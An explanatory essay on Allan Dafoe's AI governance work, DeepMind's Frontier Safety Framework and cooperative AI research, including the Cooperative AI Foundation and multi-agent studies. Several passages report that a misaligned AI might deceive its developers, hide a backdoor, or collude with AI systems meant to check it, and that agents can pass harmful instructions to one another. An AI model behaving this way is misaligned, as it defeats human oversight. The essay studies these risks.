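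This reasoning makes sense for a single company, since one that holds back alone gives up its product and prevents little harm. But if two companies both reason this way, each can use the other's weak safeguards to justify relaxing its own, even if both would prefer strong safeguards everywhere. Dafoe described this kind of cooperation problem in 2018. The rules for accepting risk do not include a promise to hold a model back if rivals do the same, although Dafoe and his DeepMind co-authors had explained in their 2020 paper how such conditional commitments can solve a Prisoner's Dilemma. For models that accelerate AI research, the company does not count rivals' weak safeguards as a reason for deployment, though it may still match their security. This distinction is sensible because a rival's carelessness does not make a company's own system easier to control.

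The Framework mentions structural risk briefly, as one way in which automating AI research could lead to severe harm, but its thresholds measure what a model can do. In the interview, Dafoe explained that testing a model misses structural risks, just as testing a train would not have revealed how railways could affect war. According to some historians, railways gave an advantage to whichever country mobilised its army first, and made mobilisation hard to stop once it had begun. Dafoe concluded that structural risks usually need action by governments, and international action where they cross borders.

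Dafoe also said that it would be bad for companies and for society if each company kept its own framework, and he hoped they would agree on a common standard. Google DeepMind (2025) expressed a similar hope when it released version 2.0. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether developers should be judging the danger of their own products at all. He added that most developers said they wanted binding rules but had yet to lobby for a law that would seriously burden them. Dafoe answered that governments and outside evaluators should have important roles, and described the Framework as a kind of proto-regulation that could later constrain the industry.

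Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind still decides for itself which risks are acceptable. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the stronger security standard but criticises the reliance on internal judgement and the limited external accountability. Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, does include independent external testing, which gives the company better evidence for its decisions.

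### When safer methods make a race riskier

Dafoe's 2020 essay treated better safety techniques as a way to make a race less deadly, which suggests they might help even without cooperation. GovAI's page on Dafoe lists among Dafoe's publications a web app for exploring a model of the "safety-performance tradeoff". In this model, however, safer methods can lead competitors to take more risk, because they can use the extra safety to push for more performance.

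An invented example shows how this can happen. Two developers each choose between a cautious system and a fast one. A fast system beats a cautious one, and if both choose the same kind, each has an even chance of winning. The winner gains 10, but its system may cause a disaster, in which case each developer loses 100. At first the chance of disaster is 2 percent if a cautious system wins and 8 percent if a fast one does. Then a safety breakthrough halves both figures. The table shows one developer's expected payoff.

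| | Both cautious | Only this developer fast | Only the rival fast | Both fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the breakthrough | 3 | 2 | −8 | −3 |
| After the breakthrough | 4 | 6 | −4 | 1 |

Before the breakthrough, a developer who expects the rival to be cautious does best by being cautious too, as in the Stag Hunt. Afterwards, being fast gives a developer a higher payoff whatever the rival does, so the developers face a Prisoner's Dilemma. If they had trusted each other before, the breakthrough raises the chance of disaster from 2 to 4 percent and cuts each developer's payoff from 3 to 1. A developer without a rival would stay cautious, and the risk would fall to 1 percent.

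The result depends on the numbers. A breakthrough that cut both risks by more than three quarters would leave the world safer than before, even if both developers went fast. So the argument is not a reason to stop safety research, but it suggests that the benefit depends partly on whether competitors can agree to keep the extra safety.

### Does competition leave people a choice?

Dafoe's public statements since the move include a chapter in the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* and the 2025 interview, in which he returns to the question of whether people control technology. He argues that military and economic competition forces groups to adopt new technology. This is his reply to opponents of technological determinism, who used to say that technology merely opens a door and forces nobody through it. In his view, any group can ignore a new technology for a while, but once another group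 gains an advantage from it, the rest have to adopt it or lose resources to that group.

Dafoe's main example is still Japan. In his account, its rulers brought the gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns, and the country eventually lost the technology. This lasted roughly 200 years, until American steamships arrived in 1853. He takes a second example from the historian Thomas Hughes. Britain kept its local power stations, which Hughes thought suited its idea of democracy, until they became too expensive in the Second World War and the country moved towards a national grid.

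Critics usually object that this view denies people agency. Many historians and sociologists of technology, known as social constructivists, argue that people choose which technologies to build and how. If everyone describes a technology as inevitable, its makers have an excuse and citizens stop imagining alternatives. Some critics now make this argument about AGI.

Dafoe answers that people who want to change history need a realistic idea of where their efforts will meet resistance, so they can work where the effects will last. Dafoe also thinks the critics overlook competition because they study individual decisions up close, and wars are rare at that scale even though they matter enormously over centuries. In Dafoe's analogy, scientists who study how wind and thrown rocks make waves would be wrong to dismiss a colleague who notices that the tides follow the Moon.

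This is a good reply to anyone who denies that competition constrains societies, but it does not show how tightly competition constrains their choices about AI. Dafoe chose Japan because the outside pressure there was unusually clear, and he admits that few cases are like it. Even in Japan, the rulers' choice held for about two centuries, which Wiblin attributed to the protection of the sea. Wiblin also doubted that fear of invasion shapes how Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, plans its cities. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined, but said that appeals to national security still influence domestic politics. That partly supports the critics, since such appeals can work whether or not the threat is real. Dafoe had warned in 2018 that talk of an arms race can help cause one, and telling people that competition leaves them no choice could likewise help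 make it true.

### Cooperative AI in the 2025 interview

Wiblin presented the discussion of cooperative AI as covering work from before DeepMind, and Dafoe spoke about it in a personal capacity. Dafoe repeated that alignment is not enough for a good outcome, and added that fully solving it may not be necessary either. He argued that if developers could trust their models only within certain limits, a world that coordinated well could keep the models within those limits. He therefore considers global coordination almost necessary and sufficient for things to go well.

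The argument only works if people know where the limits are. Elsewhere in the interview, Dafoe says that a misaligned system might deceive its developers about the problem. In that case, even a perfectly coordinated world could agree to deploy a dangerous system.

Wiblin objected that AI agents need to cooperate to be useful, so companies will develop the skill anyway. Dafoe accepted much of this, and pointed out that the same argument applies to alignment, because assistants that misbehave make poor products. The aim is to develop the skill earlier than the market would, much as someone could have invented the seatbelt before the car.

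Dafoe uses the term "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the idea that advanced AI will become good enough at cooperating to solve the world's coordination problems by itself. He associates it with the researchers Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman. If the hypothesis is true, there is little need to start work on cooperative AI early, but Dafoe gives several reasons to doubt it. People share a biology and can often guess what others want, whereas AI systems might have very unfamiliar goals, including a taste for all-or-nothing gambles that most people would refuse. It might help if AI systems could inspect each other's internal workings, but a system that is negotiating has little reason to allow this. It could also hide a backdoor, a secret trigger that completely changes its behaviour.

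Dafoe also takes little comfort from how agreeable today's chatbots are. Cooperative skill is different from niceness, and people who send an AI agent to negotiate will want it to represent them faithfully. One of his suggestions is to seal two such agents in a box that releases only a proposed deal or a notice that they found none. The agents could then share private information without giving the other side an advantage.

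Dafoe thinks one of the biggest dangers of the cooperative AI programme is probably collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check one another. Some safety researchers would prefer AI that is brilliant at materials science but socially naive, so that it cannot outwit people. Dafoe names Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares as past defenders of this view. He prefers to develop cooperative skill early, because he thinks fast technical progress will cause disruptions that societies can manage only by working together. But he regards the question as open, and wants researchers in the field to spend a significant share of their effort on finding out whether this approach is a good one.

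## 2021 to 2026: the Cooperative AI Foundation and the research that followed

The *Nature* comment of May 2021 also announced a new charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation. On its first website, the foundation credited a $15 million commitment to the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit, and listed five prospective trustees: Dafoe, Horvitz, Hadfield, Amodei and Ruairi Donnelly. The foundation now credits the $15 million to Macroscopic Ventures.

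The Oxford Martin School describes Dafoe as a founder of the charity. He has been a trustee since 30 June 2021, according to Open Charities' *Cooperative AI Foundation*, which reproduces data from the charity register. Hadfield chairs the board. The foundation spent about £92,000 in 2022 and about £4.1 million over the next two years. It had six employees in 2024.

Much of the Cooperative AI Foundation's money goes to academic research. Its listed grants include $500,000 for a laboratory that Vincent Conitzer set up at Carnegie Mellon University. The foundation also pays for doctoral fellowships and runs seminars, summer schools and contests. It favours "differential progress", meaning work that improves cooperative skills more than skills that are equally useful for deception or threats. This turns a suggestion from the 2020 agenda into a rule for choosing grants. The rule is hard to apply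 because, as the foundation points out, the same skill can be used to cooperate or to deceive and threaten.

In June 2026 the foundation opened a research fund of up to $10 million with Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and ARIA, a British research funding agency. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* invites work in four areas:

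- realistic environments for testing many agents together
- the science of how networks of agents behave and fail
- systems for establishing agents' identity, reputation and commitments
- ways to monitor and control agents after their release

All four concern the dangers of AI agents deployed by different people and companies, rather than tools that help people cooperate with each other. Shah found such tools the most promising part of the agenda, and the foundation still counts them as part of its mission.

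The foundation is also reconsidering its direction. In its job notice *Chief Executive Officer* (2026), it told applicants that AI had advanced faster than expected and that "even our foundational understanding of what cooperative AI means" might have to change. In *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, Fernández Ashman (2026) announced that Brigit Goebelbecker of the UK AI Security Institute would take the job in October.

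### The 2025 report on multi-agent risks

The foundation's first technical report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), already showed the shift in focus towards danger. Its lead author, Lewis Hammond, is the foundation's research director. The report divides failures among AI agents into three types, according to the agents' goals and whether people want them to cooperate.

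| Failure | Meaning | Example from the report |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents share a goal but choose actions that don't fit together | One model trained on American driving rules and one trained on Indian rules failed to clear a path for an emergency vehicle in 31 of 40 simulations; models without this training failed in 2 of 40 |
| Conflict | Agents with partly different goals miss an outcome that would be better for some and worse for none | In tests where language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution, even the best models exhausted the resource in nearly half of the runs |
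| Collusion | Agents cooperate where people want them to compete | After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28 percent in markets with two competitors |

The driving result shows that such a failure is possible, but not how common it would be, because the experimenters deliberately trained the models on incompatible rules. The petrol example is stronger evidence of actual harm, since it comes from a real market.

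Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as models get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because more capable agents may pursue their own interests more effectively. This difference is a partial answer to Wiblin's objection that companies will develop cooperative skill anyway. Companies have a strong reason to stop their own agents from getting in each other's way, but less reason to make them fair to a competitor's agents or to stop them from colluding profitably.

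The report also lists seven risk factors that make these failures more likely. Two of them, private information and the difficulty of making credible commitments, were already central to the 2020 agenda. The other five come mostly from the study of complex systems, evolution and computer security:

- **Network effects:** a small change in one agent or in the connections between agents changes how the whole group behaves.
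- **Selection pressures:** training or market competition favours agents that behave badly.
- **Destabilising dynamics:** agents react to each other in a feedback loop, as trading programs did in the 2010 flash crash.
- **Emergent agency:** harmless systems combine into a group with new abilities or goals.
- **Multi-agent security:** attackers exploit the connections between agents, for example by passing a harmful instruction from one to the next.

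The 2025 report is organised around how groups of agents go wrong, which is more useful to someone who has to test or regulate them than the 2020 agenda's focus on the skills agents need to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues overstate the change when they also present their discussion of collusion as a difference from earlier agendas, because Dafoe and colleagues had already discussed price-fixing by algorithms. But the 2020 agenda treated collusion as a side effect of a generally beneficial skill, whereas the 2025 report makes it one of the three main failures.

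### Melting Pot: cooperating with strangers

Researchers have tested parts of the 2020 agenda experimentally, and some of the most substantial studies come from DeepMind. An agent that cooperates well with the partners it trained with may cooperate badly with others. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced 21 simple video-game worlds and about 85 test scenarios to measure this.

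In a world called Clean Up, for example, players earn rewards by picking berries, but the berries stop growing if nobody cleans the river. Cleaning earns nothing, so each player would rather leave it to the others. After training, the agents enter the same world with unfamiliar computer-controlled players, one of which cleans only if others do. In some scenarios the trained agents are the majority, and in others they are newcomers who must fit in. Another test fills the world with copies of a single agent to see what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

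Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms, along with a "prosocial" version of each in which all the players shared their rewards. Overall, the prosocial agents did worse than the selfish ones when they played with strangers. In a version of the Stag Hunt, two of the prosocial agents did about as well as their selfish counterparts in training, but much worse in the tests. They had only met partners who cooperated, so they had not learned to protect themselves from players who did not.

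In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random play. Prosocial agents also usually raised the scores of the strangers around them, a benefit the main score did not count. Leibo and colleagues concluded that a good agent must balance selfishness and generosity according to the situation. This fits the 2020 paper's case for conditional cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

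The main limitation is that the agents had no language, so they could not negotiate or make explicit promises. They also trained separately for each world, so Melting Pot tests whether an agent can handle new partners but not a new kind of problem.

### Diplomacy: keeping and breaking agreements

A second DeepMind study, *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022), did give agents a way to make promises. It used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete to control Europe and can make agreements before each turn. The researchers started with programs that already played without communicating and added two ways of making deals. In the simpler one, two players could agree not to attack each other on the next turn. In the other, they could agree on every move each would make.

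To find good deals, the agents simulated what might happen under different agreements and looked for one with a high *Nash product*, which is one player's gain over having no deal multiplied by the other player's gain. This measure favours deals that both sides have a reason to accept. Suppose one deal would raise the players' chances of winning by 10 and 2 percentage points, and another would raise both by 5. The first has the larger total gain, but the agents would prefer the second because its product is 25 rather than 20.

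At first, the researchers made agreements binding. Agents that could agree on exact moves won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not communicate, and those limited to peace agreements won up to 56 percent more often. The advantage grew with the number of communicating players. But only one player can win a game of Diplomacy. If six of the seven players communicate and every game has a winner, a ratio of 2.49 means that each communicator wins about 15.6 percent of games and the outsider about 6.3 percent. If all seven were equal, each would win about 14.3 percent. The six each gain a little and the outsider loses more than half of its chances, so the experiment shows both successful cooperation and the harm to outsiders that Dafoe and colleagues had worried about.

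The researchers then allowed agents to break their agreements. Even simple cheats won almost three times as often as agents that always kept their agreements. But when most of the other agents retaliated against anyone who broke a deal, simple cheats won less often than honest agents. A cheat that adapted to this threat did best by breaking its agreements very rarely.

Even with punishment, the adapted cheat had a slight advantage. Punishing others also put the punisher at a disadvantage, so agents that kept learning might stop doing it. The study covered only fixed-format agreements about the next turn, which left out long-term promises and most of what makes human negotiation difficult, such as vague wording and persuasion.

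### Concordia: language-model agents

Language models can handle those parts of negotiation. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how Meta's program Cicero played the full game of Diplomacy in 2022, negotiating in ordinary language. Cicero's developers reported human-level play. Cicero superseded the DeepMind study as a measure of how well AI could negotiate, but it did not supersede the study's findings on punishment, which concern what makes honesty advantageous.

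In 2023, DeepMind researchers released Concordia, software for simulating social situations in text. Each character is a language-model agent, and a "game master", as in a tabletop role-playing game, decides what happens when a character tries to do something. The Cooperative AI Foundation worked with researchers from DeepMind and several universities to organise a contest using Concordia in 2024. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues published the results in December 2025 in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*.

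Twenty-five teams entered agents, which all had to use the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams competed by writing code that managed the model's memory and reasoning. The agents haggled over fruit, decided whether to join a strike, chose a pub with friends, played games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma on a reality show, and negotiated an alliance between two villages threatened by raiders. Teams could practise in public scenarios, but the organisers tested the agents in 14 hidden ones.

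The average score was 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 was the theoretical maximum for a scenario. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. Scores were typically 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Persuasion most distinguished the best agents from the baseline.

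Smith and colleagues found that agents often lost track of their goals or failed to follow the strategy in their own code, and the researchers attribute much of this to the underlying model, Gemma 2. Frontier models in late 2026 are far more capable than this small model, so its low score is weak evidence about how well they cooperate. Several teams' agents also did much better in the practice scenarios than in the hidden ones, and this is the finding most likely to last. Melting Pot's agents had shown the same weakness three years earlier, although they learned in a completely different way.

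Contests of this kind can also reward spiteful behaviour, a problem the Cooperative AI Foundation addresses in *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* (2026). If only rank matters, an agent that gives up one point to make a rival lose three improves its position, even though both end up with less. The danger is greatest when the finalists play each other, as they did in the Concordia contest.

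Newer research looks more closely at how language models deal with each other. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compares the tactics that people and models use in conversation, whereas earlier work mostly recorded who won. *Colosseum* (2026) addresses how to detect collusion between agents that are supposed to be working for their users. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues noted that methods for getting agents to reward each other for cooperating had barely been applied beyond simple game-playing programs. In September 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation published Emanuel Tewolde's introduction to CoopEval, a framework for comparing ways to support cooperation among language-model agents.

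### How much of this research can be traced to Dafoe?

Dafoe is not an author of the 2025 report or any of the three DeepMind studies, though Hammond and colleagues thank Dafoe for discussions. The more direct connection is through Dafoe's co-authors on the 2020 agenda.

| Work | Authors who also co-wrote the agenda | Foundation's role | Earlier roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melting Pot, 2021 | Leibo, Graepel | None known in the original study; co-organised a contest in 2023 | DeepMind research on social dilemmas from 2017 |
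| Diplomacy study, 2022 | McKee, Graepel, Bachrach | None known | AI research on the game since the 1980s |
| Concordia contest, 2024 | Leibo | Organised it and sponsored it with DeepMind | Test design adapted from Melting Pot |
| Multi-agent risks report, 2025 | Hughes, Leibo, Larson | Led and published it | Several research agendas from 2019 and 2020 |

DeepMind's work on cooperation predates the agenda, which suggests that its interest in the subject did not come from Dafoe. In 2017, two years before the agenda's first draft, Joel Leibo, Thore Graepel and three colleagues published a study of sequential social dilemmas, in which learning agents repeatedly choose between their own interests and the group's. Edward Hughes and Kevin McKee joined Leibo and Graepel for a 2018 study, which found that agents averse to unequal rewards cooperated better. Clean Up comes from that study. These four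 researchers brought an existing programme to the agenda, so some of the influence ran from DeepMind to Dafoe.

Citations are only modest evidence of influence. Leibo and colleagues cite the agenda once, when they suggest that another measure of fairness might help research on cooperative AI, and the design of Melting Pot doesn't depend on it. Smith and colleagues cite it for the view that tests should vary an agent's partners, incentives and social roles, which is closer to the purpose of their contest. Hammond and colleagues rely on it more, citing it as one source for their claim that aligned agents can still come into conflict if the people they serve want different things.

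Dafoe's background shows most clearly in the report's use of political science. Hammond and colleagues cite Fearon's work on the causes of war in their discussion of conflict. But Jesse Clifton, who had published a separate agenda on cooperation and conflict in 2020, helped lead that part of the report, so the idea may have come through him.

There is better evidence that Dafoe helped name and organise the field. Norman and Hammond (2025), in *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees*, credit two papers that Graepel co-wrote with launching cooperative AI as a field. They appear to mean the 2020 agenda and the *Nature* comment, and Dafoe was the first author of both. Norman and Hammond are senior staff of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that grew out of those papers, so they are not neutral judges of the papers' importance. But the foundation has also brought people and money to the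 subject. According to its *Concordia Contest* (2025), the contest's main aim was to build a community of researchers, and 197 people took part, including Tewolde, who later introduced CoopEval.

Dafoe shares the credit for this organising work with the other founders, the funder and the staff who run the programmes. It is also hard to know how much of the research would have happened anyway. DeepMind was already studying social dilemmas, and the spread of AI agents would probably have drawn attention to how they interact. The foundation's effect is easiest to see in work it paid for or organised, such as the contests, Conitzer's laboratory and the 2025 report.

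Dafoe's role in founding a charity that supports cooperative AI research does not show that Dafoe directed the research. Dafoe's published job titles at DeepMind concern strategy, safety and governance, and do not show that Dafoe managed the Melting Pot, Diplomacy or Concordia teams. DeepMind's contribution to the 2026 fund does not show this either. Dafoe works for DeepMind and is a trustee of another partner in the fund, but Hammond's announcement of the fund does not mention Dafoe.
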